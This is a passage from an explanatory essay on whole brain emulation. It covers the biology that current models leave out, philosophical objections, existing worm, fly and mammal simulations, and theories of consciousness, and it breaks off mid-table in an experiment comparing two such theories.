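- use at least point neurons, such as integrate-and-fire neurons;
- run at the timescale of neuronal spiking.

The website's threshold for "whole brain" is at least 95% of neurons across 95% of the brain's volume, which is stricter than the full report's 90% of neurons.

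The list doesn't mention learning, modulating chemicals or any cells other than neurons. Max Schons, who led the project, argues in his essay *Building Brains on a Computer* that any viable emulation must include certain non-neuronal cells, modulatory systems such as hormones, and changes in the wiring due to activity. He adds that no existing model has all of these. So a model could satisfy the website's list and still behave very unlike a person.

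Plasticity, the lasting change of synapses with experience, would be the most obvious loss. Sandberg and Bostrom expect a copy without it to resemble a severely confused person who cannot form new memories. It might hold a thought for a few seconds, since short-term memory may depend on ongoing neural activity. But it would probably be worse off than the amnesic patient H.M., who could still improve at mirror drawing. It might get through a short conversation but would fail any test lasting days.

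Neuromodulators, such as serotonin and dopamine, change how neurons respond to other signals. They affect mood, learning, perception and wakefulness. Without them, a copy might have every memory but be unable to fall asleep or calm down after a fright. Scientists knew of more than 200 by 2008, and Sandberg and Bostrom thought it very likely that emulation would also need some that nobody had yet discovered.

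Whether a copy must model glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, is less certain. Glia insulate nerve fibres, which speeds up signals, and a modeller can capture that by setting the right delays. But they also pass slow waves of calcium to one another and can excite or inhibit nearby neurons. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that modelling glia would increase storage at least tenfold if these effects turn out to be important and fine-grained. Computation would increase less, because glial signals take seconds.

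Gap junctions are channels that let current pass directly between two neurons, without a chemical transmitter. They help groups of neurons fire in step, so a copy without them might get the timing of some rhythms wrong. Sandberg and Bostrom describe them as relatively rare in mammals, though the retina and some areas involved in movement and balance have them. Neurons can also affect each other without any junction, because the current from one cell's spike can flow through its neighbours and make them more or less likely to fire. These electric-field effects seem to be confined to a few places, such as the olfactory system. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that modelling them throughout the brain would take about ten terabytes of memory, and they rate both glia and electric-field effects as only possibly necessary.

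Nobody can settle these questions yet by testing a simulation of a whole human brain, because even the basic wiring data do not exist. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain covers about 0.2% of the brain, and the largest human piece about 0.00007%. People had fully checked only 104 of the roughly 16,000 neurons identified in the human piece. The electron microscopes used for this work also reveal little about which receptors and channels each cell has, although newer methods can label some of these molecules. Schons considers the shortage of data for setting neurons' parameters a greater obstacle than computing power. The Allen Institute, a research organization that took part in the 2025 report, wrote in May 2026 that human emulation was probably a few decades away, and that scientists might have to infer what some neurons do from their connections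 and the molecules they release.

### Mandelbaum's objection

The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, used this kind of missing biology to argue against whole brain emulation. He thinks emulation appeals to people largely because of the idea that copying the connectome would copy the mind. But a connectome is an anatomical wiring diagram that omits neuromodulators, hormones such as testosterone, and electrical connections between neurons, all of which clearly affect psychology. Even in the worm *C. elegans*, which has only about 300 neurons, modulators act on every neuron and synapse. Some drugs quickly make people fall asleep or hallucinate, probably without altering any connections.

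This is a good argument that a connectome alone does not determine behaviour. Two brains with the same wiring could behave very differently because one is drugged. But Sandberg and Bostrom proposed copying more than the wiring. Their level 5 includes the effects of modulators, and they called modulatory interactions "probably crucial".

Mandelbaum expects defenders of emulation to fall back on what he calls subneural functionalism, the view that the organization that matters lies below the level of the neuron. He replies that emulation would then lose its main attraction, that people could copy a mind without needing vastly more knowledge and data. He argues that if a copy had to match the brain molecule for molecule, people could not make one even in the medium to long term.

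However, a model can include more detail than whole neurons without including every molecule. If a neuron's response to dopamine depends on the local concentration, a model can store that concentration as one number instead of tracking individual molecules. Sandberg and Bostrom cite simulations in which dopamine from a single release is detectable up to 20 micrometres away. A brain of 1.4 litres contains about 175 billion cubes with sides of that length, so tracking 200 modulators in every cube would take 35 trillion numbers. That is a modest amount for a brain with up to 1,000 trillion synapses. It would be harder to find out which receptors each neuron has and how they change its firing. Mandelbaum is right that modulators make emulation more difficult, but the difficulty is mostly in measurement, and is much less than that of copying every molecule.

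His second argument is that if consciousness requires living tissue, an emulation would have no feelings. Without feelings it might have no desires, he suggests, and without desires it would not do anything on its own. This is an unconvincing objection to step (3), because a copy that reproduces the physical causes of a person's speech and movement will produce the same speech and movement, whether or not we say that it desires anything. The argument would work only if feelings had physical effects that the model left out, and in that case premise (2) would already be false.

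### Small errors and exact choices

Even a model with all the right biology would start with slightly wrong values. To illustrate, suppose an error starts at one part in a million of its greatest possible size and grows e-fold, or about 2.7 times, every 50 milliseconds. It reaches full size when

10⁻⁶ × e^(t/50 ms) = 1, so t = 50 ms × ln(10⁶) ≈ 691 ms

or about 0.7 seconds. Better measurement hardly helps. Making the starting error a thousand times smaller would delay the divergence by only another 0.35 seconds.

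Real brains correct many small errors instead of amplifying them. Someone reaching for a cup, for example, watches their hand and adjusts its path. But when two options are closely balanced, a tiny difference could decide between them, and each choice changes what happens next. No scan could be precise enough to predict everything a person will say and do over the following week. Random noise also affects the living brain after the scan, and the copy would not share that noise.

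A person's habits and abilities seem to depend on lasting features of the brain more than on its exact activity at one moment, so a copy could probably reproduce the range of things the person might do without matching that activity. Similarly, forecasters can't tell whether it will rain in Paris on a given day six months from now, but they know roughly how often it rains there at that time of year, because that depends on lasting features of the climate. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that people can come back as the same people after a coma, or after nearly drowning in cold water stopped their brain activity for a time. If a scan failed to record ongoing activity, the copy would probably lose its memory of the period just before the scan but keep the person's character.

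So if someone chooses coffee over tea on 70% of mornings, a faithful copy should also choose coffee about 70% of the time, though not on the same mornings. Errors in the brain's lasting settings are more worrying than errors in its momentary state, because they can change the copy's usual range of behavior. Receptors that were slightly too sensitive might make the copy a little more impulsive every day, and this would not average out as noise does. Such a change could also be hard to notice. If the copy chose coffee 60% of the time, observers would need to record about 180 mornings each for the copy and the original before the difference reached twice its standard error.

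Rounding is a much smaller problem for a digital simulation of the brain than wrong measurements or missing biology. Some people doubt that a computer could ever be accurate enough, because quantities in the brain vary continuously and a computer stores only a limited number of digits. But noise in the brain hides very fine differences. Sandberg and Bostrom note that in electrical recordings from brain tissue, firing neurons commonly cause fluctuations of around a millivolt, against background noise of tens of microvolts. If the signal is about 100 times the noise, seven binary digits, which distinguish 128 levels, are enough to record it about as finely as the noise allows, and computers routinely use 32 or 64.

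### Penrose's objection

If the physicist Roger Penrose is right that no computer can reproduce human thought, adding detail to a computer simulation of a brain will not make it think like a human. His main argument, in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), starts with a formal system F, which is a set of axioms and mechanical rules for proving statements. F is assumed to be consistent and to include basic arithmetic. Kurt Gödel showed how to construct a sentence G that amounts to "F cannot prove G". Because F is consistent, it cannot prove G, so G is true. Penrose held that mathematicians can see that G is true and can therefore do something F cannot. He applied this reasoning to every such system and concluded that no mechanical procedure captures mathematicians' insight.

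The usual reply is that the mathematician has shown only that G is true if F is consistent, and F can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician must know that F is consistent. This may be easy for a simple system, but a system that described all of a mathematician's own reasoning would be so complicated that the mathematician might be unable to establish its consistency.

Another reply is that human mathematicians make mistakes and sometimes contradict themselves, and a faithful copy would do the same. The computer would follow its rules for updating neurons perfectly, but the simulated person could still say false things. Gödel's theorem limits what a consistent system can prove, but it does not prevent a program from reproducing what a fallible person says.

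Penrose also needed a physical process in the brain that no computer could reproduce. He proposed that it involved quantum states and would be explained by a theory of gravity that physicists do not yet have. He and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff later proposed that it happens in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells. Sandberg and Bostrom cite calculations by the physicist Max Tegmark that such quantum states would break down within 10⁻¹³ seconds, about ten billion times faster than normal neural activity. Supporters have replied that the brain may be able to protect these states for longer. Sandberg and Bostrom find no evidence that quantum effects matter in the brain beyond their role in ordinary chemistry.

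Evidence that the brain relies on quantum effects wouldn't be enough to support Penrose's argument. An ordinary computer can calculate what standard quantum mechanics predicts, although the time and memory required can become impractically large, and a quantum computer might manage where an ordinary one could not. Premise (2) would be false in principle only if the brain relied on a new kind of physics that no algorithm could simulate. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that if emulations kept failing and nobody could find another explanation, this would be some evidence for uncomputable processes in the brain. At present, missing data and missing biology are enough to explain why a brain model fails.

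## What have brain simulations reproduced so far?

Nobody has simulated a human brain accurately enough to test step (3), but people have simulated smaller nervous systems for decades. A virtual animal's lifelike movement can be misleading, because the builders may have programmed or trained that movement separately. To judge a simulation, we need to know what its builders measured in a real animal, what they guessed or adjusted, how the model behaved, and which part of the model produced that behavior.

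### The worm

The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons. John White and colleagues published its wiring diagram in 1986, after years of tracing neurons by hand through electron microscope images. They found about 5,000 chemical synapses, 600 gap junctions and 2,000 connections from neurons to muscles. The diagram combined parts of several worms. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, up to half of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age.

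Forty years later, nobody has a simulation that does everything a worm does. Real worms crawl, search for food, sleep, and learn to avoid smells they associate with harm. OpenWorm, a community project that began in 2011, produced a virtual worm that can crawl in a basic way. Its wiring came from real worms, but scientists had recorded from only a few of the worm's ion channels, so the project had to estimate others from related channels in other species. Signals passed only from the neurons to the body, so the virtual worm could not use sensory feedback to adjust its movements.

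A 2024 model called BAAIWorm added this feedback. Its virtual worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical, and what it senses along the way affects how it moves. The model includes 136 neurons, each divided into tiny compartments with up to 14 types of ion channel. The team checked five of these neurons against electrical recordings and used those five to set the parameters of similar neurons. The team had no measurements of most synaptic strengths, so they adjusted them until the correlations between neurons' activity roughly matched those recorded in real worms. When they removed the synapses or gap junctions from this fitted network, the virtual worm could no longer move forward properly, which shows that the network was helping to produce the movement.

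Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, tested how much the wiring alone can predict. They engineered worms whose neurons responded to purple light and glowed when active. They held 113 of these worms still, stimulated one neuron every 30 seconds, and recorded how other neurons in the head responded. They measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all pairs in the head. In 1,310 of these pairs, or 6%, the second neuron responded consistently enough to pass a strict statistical test.

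The team then stimulated the same neurons in a computer model based on the wiring. Pairs predicted to respond strongly did tend to respond more. But across all pairs, R² was below zero, meaning the predictions were less accurate than assuming the same average response for every pair. When the team fitted the strengths and signs of the known connections to the measurements, the agreement improved but was still poor.

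One reason is that worm neurons also communicate without synapses, by releasing neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that drift through the fluid between cells. Stimulating a neuron called RID activated three types of neuron to which it has almost no wired connection. These responses shrank or disappeared in mutant worms that could not release neuropeptides normally. The team found 53 pairs of neurons that seemed to communicate only in this way. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no worm simulation up to 2025 included neuropeptides.

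The wiring may predict signals better in a healthy worm than it did in this experiment. The engineered worms moved much less than normal ones, and some of the model's timing assumptions may have been wrong. Randi and colleagues also suggest that drifting molecules may matter less in larger brains, where they have further to travel.

The measured responses predicted the worm's spontaneous activity better than the wiring did. So at least part of the problem was missing information, which experiments could supply. This counts against trying to copy a brain from its wiring diagram alone, but it is not a general objection to emulation. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) describes one way modellers can use such measurements, which is to stimulate simulated neurons one at a time and compare the responses with Randi's map.

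### A fly brain without a body

The fruit fly has hundreds of times as many neurons as the worm, but a very simple model of its brain has made some accurate predictions. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues built the model from a connectome of one female fly's brain (*A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, 2024). They used an early version of the connectome with 127,400 neurons. FlyWire, the project that made the connectome, reports 139,255 neurons in the published version.

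Every neuron in the model was an identical leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. The only differences were in its connections and whether it excited or inhibited other neurons. If neuron j had n synapses onto neuron i, the strength of the connection was

w = ±n × 0.275 millivolts

with a plus sign if j was excitatory and a minus sign if it was inhibitory. The team took the signs from a program that predicts which transmitter a neuron uses from microscope images of its synapses. Most of the other constants came from earlier studies of flies. With these values, a resting neuron fires if spikes reach it through about 160 excitatory synapses at once.

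The team adjusted only one number, the 0.275. They chose it so that when sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second, a motor neuron called MN9 fired at about 80% of its maximum rate. MN9 lifts the largest segment of the proboscis, the tube that a fly extends to feed. The team therefore set the strength of this one response in advance, but they did not tune the model to make its other predictions correct.

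To test whether the wiring mattered, they randomly shuffled the connection strengths. Sugar activated MN9 in every run with the real strengths, but in only 1 of 100 runs with shuffled strengths. The shuffled brains had the same number of neurons and the same mix of strong and weak connections, so the response depended on which neurons those connections joined.

The team then compared the model with living flies. They activated 106 types of neuron in the model, one type at a time, and 11 types made MN9 fire. When they used red light to activate the same 106 types in real flies, 14 types made the flies extend the proboscis, including 10 of the 11 that the model had predicted would. These results are more informative than the model's overall accuracy. It was right about 101 of the 106 types, but predicting "no" for every type would have been right about 92.

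Of the 164 predictions the team tested, 91% agreed with experiments, or 84% excluding this set of 106. Some predictions were new. Earlier work suggested that taste neurons called Ir94e attract flies to low levels of salt. However, the model predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding on weak sugar but not on strong sugar, and experiments confirmed both predictions.

The model also did well on antennal grooming, in which a fly cleans its antennae with its front legs, although the team had not used this behaviour to tune it. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons connect directly to a neuron that triggers grooming, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The model predicted that only the first group would activate that neuron strongly, and recordings from real flies confirmed this. In the model, the second group also excites inhibitory neurons that cancel its effect, which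 counting the direct synapses would not reveal.

In real flies, activating a type of neuron called Phantom makes the proboscis extend, but in the model it had no effect. Phantom inhibits a second neuron, Scapula, which inhibits a third, Roundup, that helps activate MN9. The team think that Phantom normally works by silencing Scapula, which frees Roundup to fire. But every neuron in the model is silent until something excites it, so Scapula was already silent and inhibiting it changed nothing.

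The model also wrongly predicted that neurons called Usnea would not affect feeding. The team suspected that Usnea uses neuropeptides, which the model leaves out. In Usnea alone, they reduced the activity of a gene that neurons need to make neuropeptides, and the flies fed as poorly as if Usnea had been silent. This fits their explanation, though it doesn't show that adding neuropeptides would fix the model.

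A wrong guess about a transmitter can also change a simulation's results. Glutamate can excite or inhibit neurons in flies, and the team assumed that it always inhibited them. When they made it excitatory instead, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model.

The study is good evidence that wiring carries a lot of information about simple reflexes. But the model had no body, didn't learn, and didn't simulate hunger or fullness. Its "behaviour" was the firing of a few neurons that the team knew were involved in feeding and grooming.

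### Eon's virtual fly

In March 2026, the company Eon Systems attracted a lot of attention with a video of a virtual fly. The fly walked towards some banana, stopped to clean itself, walked on and began to eat. Philip Shiu was on the team, and the brain was mainly the 2024 model. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains how the team connected it to NeuroMechFly, an existing simulation of a fly's body with 87 joints. The program repeats four steps:

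1. It turns events in the virtual world into activity in the brain's sensory neurons. Contact with food activates taste neurons, and virtual dust activates touch neurons in the antennae.
2. It calculates how the brain model responds over 15 milliseconds.
3. It reads the activity of a few neurons that carry commands out of the brain. Two of them, DNa01 and DNa02, control turning. Another, oDN1, controls forward speed, others start grooming, and MN9 starts feeding.
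4. It passes these commands to the body's controllers, which move the joints for 15 milliseconds. The new position of the body determines what the fly senses next.

The walking controllers, not the brain model, work out how to move the six legs, and researchers had trained them separately to imitate real flies. The team also chose by hand how strongly each command neuron would affect the body. The program used only a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry signals down from a real fly's brain. The simulated fly also had a model of the visual system, but the team called its activity "decorative" because it hardly affected what the fly did.

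The publicity was much less cautious. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the company planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years and eventually a human brain. Some people called the fly an "upload". Critics replied that the body could already walk without any brain model, so its walking was not evidence that anyone had copied a fly's brain.

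The critics are right about the walking, but the brain model's output did determine when the fly turned, groomed and ate. Still, a few simple rules, such as "groom when there is enough dust", might have produced a very similar video. The team could test this by shuffling the connection strengths, as Shiu and colleagues did in 2024, and checking whether the virtual fly still found and ate the banana. The team's account includes no such test.

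The team acknowledges many limitations. The model's neurons are highly simplified, and it mostly lacks learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger. It covers only a few senses and behaviours. The team says the simulated fly does not yet prove that a brain's structure is enough to recover all of an animal's behaviour. Calling the model a full emulation also seems inconsistent with the minimum requirements Shiu helped write for the 2025 report, which include representing different types of neuron.

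### The male fly and the rhythm game

Shiu's model covers only the brain, but much of the circuitry that moves a fly's legs and wings is in its ventral nerve cord, which is similar to our spinal cord. In September 2026, scientists announced a connectome of one male fly's brain and nerve cord. It contains 166,700 neurons, according to WebWire's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*. Modellers can now try to follow a signal from the senses through the brain to the neurons that drive the muscles, instead of choosing a few command neurons and linking them to a body by hand.

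Within days, people were posting videos in which the male fly's connectome seemed to play computer games, including Doom, Minecraft and the rhythm game Beat Saber. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) examined these in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* and concluded that most of the demonstrations whose code he could find did not show a full loop from sensing to movement. The creator of the Beat Saber fly said that it could play only the one track it had learned. The simulated fly made little use of what it saw.

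In other projects, people trained a flexible program to turn the connectome's activity into moves in the game, or changed the connectome itself through training. Mineault said that in such cases the connectome was "beside the point". A powerful enough program can learn to extract useful moves from the activity of many kinds of networks, including ones that are nothing like a fly's brain. If training worked equally well with a shuffled connectome, the fly's wiring would not explain the result.

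The new map adds the missing nerve cord. But as Mineault pointed out, no connectome gives the exact strength or delay of each connection, so modellers still have to guess or fit these values.

### Rats, mice and humans

The Blue Brain Project started in 2005 and built detailed simulations of small pieces of rat brain. In 2009, its founder Henry Markram said it would be possible to build a human brain within ten years. He later led the Human Brain Project, a European Union programme that began in 2013 and counted simulating the human brain among its main aims. In 2014, hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising the project's management and narrow approach. The project then changed its leadership and put more effort into shared tools and data. It ended in 2023, after spending about 600 million euros, without having simulated a whole human brain in realistic detail. It had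 produced a detailed atlas of the human brain, an online research platform, and models intended to help surgeons find where a patient's seizures start.

Blue Brain's largest recent model covers 36 cubic millimetres of rat cortex and has 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses. The team based the neurons' shapes on real cells and adjusted their ion channels to match electrical recordings. Their program placed the neurons at realistic densities. Because the team had no map of the connections, the program connected neurons where their branches came close together, then removed connections until the number of synapses was plausible. The team filled gaps in the rat data with measurements from mice, and gaps in the data on young animals with measurements from adults.

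The model produced spontaneous activity similar to that in living rats. When the team imitated signals from a whisker by injecting current, the simulated neurons responded with realistic timing. The model also reproduced the results of some experiments in which scientists had silenced chosen neurons. These are successes at modelling brain tissue, but the simulated tissue was not controlling an animal. The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac objected that the model's connections were realistic only statistically. The lobster simulations showed that circuits with very different settings can produce the same activity, so matching the activity doesn't show that the settings are right.

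An Allen Institute model of the mouse visual cortex shows why one kind of test isn't enough. It contained about 52,000 detailed neurons surrounded by 179,000 simpler ones. In 2020, the team reported comparing the model's firing with that of real neurons in mice watching moving stripes, and using the results to predict how the cortex is wired. Independent experiments confirmed some of these predictions. But a 2023 study found that the model produced the wrong pattern of electrical currents across the layers of the cortex. The researchers improved the match by changing connection strengths and adding feedback from other brain regions.

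In 2025, researchers from the Allen Institute and Japan's University of Electro-Communications simulated a whole mouse cortex on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer. Their model had about nine million neurons and 26 billion synapses. This showed that a computer can run a detailed model of this size. But nobody has mapped a whole mouse cortex synapse by synapse, so the team could not copy its exact wiring. The cortex contains only about an eighth of a mouse's neurons, and the simulation did not control a mouse's body.

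Researchers have also reached human scale by using much simpler neurons. In 2021, Tadashi Yamazaki's group published a simulation of a human-sized cerebellum with 68 billion neurons, connected according to statistical rules based on anatomical studies. They tested it on a reflex that moves the eyes to follow a moving scene, and one type of neuron fired at rates within the range observed in animals. Each simulated second took almost ten minutes to compute.

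A Chinese group built the Digital Twin Brain, which simulates 86 billion neurons, about as many as a human brain has. They estimated its connections from brain scans and adjusted its parameters to match functional MRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen caused by brain activity. Across the cortex, the simulated and real signals correlated at 0.75. The group also trained the model to predict how people would rate emotional images, and its predictions correlated with the real ratings at about 0.66. This doesn't show that the model saw the images as a person would or felt anything about them.

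### Why more neurons don't make a better copy

These human-scale models have far more neurons than Shiu's fly, but we know much less about whether any particular neuron in them behaves correctly.

| Model | Neurons | Source of the connections | What the team compared with biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAAIWorm | 136 | Worm connectome, with fitted strengths | Activity of identified neurons, and crawling |
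| Shiu and colleagues | 127,400 | Fly connectome | Effects of activating or silencing particular types of neuron |
| Blue Brain's rat cortex | 4.2 million | Closeness of simulated branches | Activity of brain tissue |
| Human-scale cerebellum | 68 billion | Statistical rules | Firing rates, at rest and during an eye reflex |
| Digital Twin Brain | 86 billion | Brain scans | Functional MRI signals and image ratings |

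The number of neurons is one of the easiest features of a brain to reproduce, because a programmer can create billions of identical neurons with a few lines of code. Giving each one the right connections and properties is much harder. Shiu's shuffled fly brains had the right number of neurons but almost never responded to sugar.

The Digital Twin Brain used scans that divide the brain into cubes three millimetres across. A 1.2-litre brain contains about 44,000 of these cubes, so each holds nearly two million neurons on average. A model can match the total signal from a cube even if almost every neuron inside it behaves incorrectly. The Digital Twin Brain also gives each neuron in the cortex about 1,000 incoming synapses on average, but estimates cited by Zanichelli and colleagues imply about 10,000 in a real human cortex. They describe the human-scale runs as feasibility studies, which mainly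 test whether computers can handle networks this large.

### Does this support step (3)?

Step (3) is about a faithful emulation of a human brain, but nobody has yet faithfully emulated any animal's brain. The evidence supports the more modest claim that copying the wiring of a small brain can reproduce some of the ways it turns sensations into commands for movement. The best evidence comes from Shiu's model, which correctly predicted the effects of many neurons after the team adjusted just one number. When the team shuffled the connections, the model's response to sugar almost always disappeared.

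The known failures have ordinary explanations, which is also mildly encouraging. The models leave out resting activity and neuropeptides, which a better model could include. But models this crude would fail for ordinary reasons even if emulation also faced a deeper obstacle, so the failure to find one so far is only weak evidence that none exists.

None of these simulations comes close to meeting any of the three standards for behaving like a human. Even the animal models reproduce only a few behaviours, mostly over a few seconds, and none has shown an animal's full ability to learn. The human-scale models do not hold conversations or make plans.

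Results from flies may also be a poor guide to humans. Mineault notes that flies' brains are wired very similarly to one another and that this wiring determines much of what they do, whereas learning shapes much more of what the mammalian cortex does. Scientists can test a fly model by switching chosen neurons on and off in living flies, but they cannot do this throughout a human brain. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that it will never be possible to record every neuron in a human brain. Builders of a human brain simulation would have to work out how most of the neurons behave from their structure and molecules, using rules that scientists had tested in smaller animals.

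For now, the case for step (3) rests mainly on the general argument that the same physical causes produce the same behaviour. A successful emulation of one particular fly would add much stronger evidence. Genetically identical flies can have different habits that last for days, such as a tendency to turn left or right. Researchers could record a fly's habits, scan its brain, and give the scan to modellers who had never seen the recordings. If the model turned the same way as that fly, and learned from new experiences as flies do, it would be a small version of what step (3) predicts for a human.

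## Does consciousness arise from modules and their interactions?

Premise (4) must mean that any system with the right functional organization would be conscious. Otherwise, (6) does not follow. Scientists such as Markram state the premise more loosely, saying that consciousness is emergent.

### Weak and strong emergence

Philosophers use "emergence" for two very different relations. A property is weakly emergent if someone who knew everything about the parts and their interactions could in principle deduce it. For example, a traffic jam can move backwards along a motorway while every car in it moves forwards. This is surprising, but explaining it requires no special law of traffic jams. Simulating drivers who brake when the car in front slows down is enough to reproduce the backward movement.

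A property is strongly emergent if it could not be deduced even from complete knowledge of the parts. If consciousness were strongly emergent, an extra law of nature would have to connect certain brain states with certain experiences. Chalmers compares such a law to the law of gravity, which holds everywhere but could conceivably have been different. He treats how strong the connection is and which physical properties it depends on as separate questions.

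The second question matters more for the copy. If consciousness is weakly emergent, it follows automatically from certain facts about the brain, but those facts might include its chemistry. Similarly, the freezing point of water is weakly emergent but depends on the particular forces between water molecules. If consciousness is strongly emergent, the copy is conscious only if the extra law applies to it. The law would apply if it were about functional organization, but not if it were about living cells. So someone can believe in strong emergence and accept (6), as Chalmers does, or believe in weak emergence and reject it.

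Strong emergence would also threaten step (3) if experience affected neurons in ways no computer could reproduce. Chalmers found little evidence for this strong form of dualism.

### The hard problem

In 1995, Chalmers gave the name "the hard problem" to the question of why physical processes in the brain are accompanied by experience at all. He contrasted it with "easy" problems, such as how the brain tells colours apart, directs attention or produces speech. The easy problems may take centuries to solve, but scientists know that solving one means finding the mechanism that does the job. For pain, they might trace the signals from a burnt finger and explain how they make the person pull the hand back, cry out and think of nothing else. It would still seem reasonable to ask why the burn hurts.

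The simulation of the traffic jam gives its length, its speed and everything else there is to know about it, so "the jam emerges from the drivers" is shorthand for an explanation we can give. Nobody can yet give such an explanation for consciousness. Saying that "consciousness emerges from the brain's modules" therefore means that experience appears when the modules interact, but doesn't explain why it does or which interactions matter.

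Some philosophers, including Daniel Dennett, have argued that the hard problem is an illusion. In their view, once scientists have explained everything the brain does, including why people insist that such an explanation leaves something out, there will be nothing more to explain. If they are right, (4) is easy to defend, because a copy that did everything the brain does, in the same way, would lack nothing needed for consciousness.

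The hard problem applies equally to living brains, which are conscious, so it isn't evidence against (4). But it rules out the most direct way of supporting (4), because nobody can derive experience from a description of the modules. Scientists can only look for the processes that accompany experience in people and then ask which features of those processes matter.

### Global workspace theory

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed the best-known modular account of consciousness in the 1980s. According to *Insights into conscious cognitive information processing*, he wanted to explain how a single, very limited stream of consciousness comes from many specialised processes that work unconsciously and in parallel. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Jean-Pierre Changeux later developed a version that describes what neurons do. Suppose that someone's phone buzzes while they are reading:

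1. **Specialised processing.** One system analyses the sound, another recognises the words on the page, and others keep track of posture and balance. The person is not conscious of any of this work.
2. **Competition.** The results compete for access to a shared "workspace", which can hold very little at once. A signal is more likely to win if it is strong, or if it matters to what the person is doing.
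3. **Ignition.** If the buzz wins, neurons with long-distance connections, especially in the prefrontal cortex at the front of the brain, begin to excite one another. Their activity suddenly grows and sustains itself.
4. **Broadcast.** The information is now available throughout the brain. The person can remember the buzz, mention it, wonder who is calling, or reach for the phone. According to the theory, this broadcast is what makes the person conscious of the buzz.

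A simple calculation shows why mutual excitation can produce a sudden jump. Let x be the activity of a group of neurons, from 0 to 1, and suppose that at each step it changes to

3x² − 2x³

If x starts at 0.45, it falls to about 0.43, then 0.39, and after eight steps it is below 0.001. If it starts at 0.55, it rises to about 0.57, then 0.61, and after eight steps it is above 0.999. Two signals of nearly equal strength therefore end up at opposite extremes. Real neurons are far more complicated, but the theory predicts this pattern for a faint image that people sometimes see and sometimes miss.

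These four steps include no reference to living cells. If the theory is true and complete, a copy with the brain's functional organization would have a workspace and be conscious. So would a much cruder program with the same architecture, even if it didn't reproduce anyone's neurons.

It's less clear that the theory is complete. Broadcasting explains how the person can report the buzz and act on it, which Chalmers would call easy problems. It does not explain why making information widely available should feel like anything. Someone who agrees with Dennett will see nothing further to explain, but someone who takes the hard problem seriously will conclude that the theory only describes a process that accompanies experience in humans.

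### The conductor model

Benitez, Pennartz and Senn (2024), in *The conductor model of consciousness, our neuromorphic twins, and the human-AI deal*, divide the job differently. They start from a problem that any brain with an imagination has to solve, which is telling what it perceives from what it makes up. Their model has four parts:

- an encoder, which turns activity in the senses into a more abstract description, such as "a lion";
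- a generator, which works in the other direction and produces sense-like activity from a description;
- a discriminator, which judges whether the activity came from outside or inside;
- a conductor, which controls the flow of information among the other three and determines when each of them learns.

The first three resemble a generative adversarial network, an AI system in which one network produces fake images and another is trained to detect them. Benitez and colleagues suggest that the brain trains itself similarly in dreams. While someone dreams of a lion, the conductor labels the dream "real". If the discriminator classifies it as not real, the mismatch produces an error signal that the generator uses to make the next dream more convincing. They suggest this is useful because someone who dreams about a lion should practise hiding from it rather than stroking it.

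In the model, a person becomes aware of the lion when the generator's expectation matches the encoder's description, and aware of it as real or imagined when the conductor's signal matches the discriminator's. Benitez and colleagues think that the conductor also controls what enters the global workspace, and that it may be in the anterior prefrontal and anterior cingulate cortex, perhaps working with the thalamus.

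Benitez and colleagues' model gives each module a definite job, and scientists could look for circuits that do these jobs. But they assume that labelling activity as real is the basis of conscious sensation. The software that trains an ordinary adversarial network also labels images as real or generated for its discriminator, and few people think that this software is aware of anything. Their model requires other things, including a sense of self and signals that represent threats and needs, but they don't show why these would produce experience. They propose a test that examines a machine's circuits as well as its behaviour, but accept that a machine could pass without having experiences.

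They also compare consciousness to the number i, the square root of −1, which does not exist among the ordinary "real" numbers but emerges when mathematicians try to solve equations such as x² = −1. The comparison supports a weaker conclusion than they want. Mathematicians can build i entirely out of real numbers, by treating pairs of them as single objects and multiplying the pairs by the rule

(a, b) × (c, d) = (ac − bd, ad + bc)

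Then i is the pair (0, 1), and multiplying it by itself gives (−1, 0), which plays the role of −1. Every fact about i follows from this rule, so i is like the traffic jam. Consciousness is puzzling because, unlike i, nobody knows how to build it out of physical facts.

### A test of two theories

Scientists can at least test which brain processes accompany experience. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest such test, which compared global workspace theory with integrated information theory. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a system's power to influence itself as a whole, beyond what its parts could do separately. Supporters of both theories and neutral researchers agreed in advance on the experiment, the predictions and what would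 count as failure.

The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes. Each picture stayed on the screen for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds, and some were turned to the left or right. Participants pressed a button when they saw one of two targets, such as a particular face. This let the researchers separate brain activity due to seeing a picture from activity due to doing the task. They scanned 120 people with functional MRI and measured the magnetic fields from the brains of another 102. The other 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes inside their skulls.

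Workspace theory predicted that the prefrontal cortex would be important, and integrated information theory predicted that the back of the cortex would be.

| What the team measured | Workspace prediction | Integrated information prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where activity shows what the person sees | The front of the cortex has this information | The back has it, and the front adds nothing | The back had it, and adding the front did not help. The front showed the kind of picture, but not which one, and its orientation weakly at best |
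| How long the activity lasts | A burst at the front when the picture appears and another when it disappears | Activity at the back for as long as the picture is visible | The front had the first burst but not the second. Some activity at the back lasted, but information about orientation did not |
| Which areas synchronise | The front and the areas for faces or objects, briefly | Areas within the back, for as long as the picture is visible | Neither pattern appeared on the agreed measure. On another measure, both links appeared, but only briefly |

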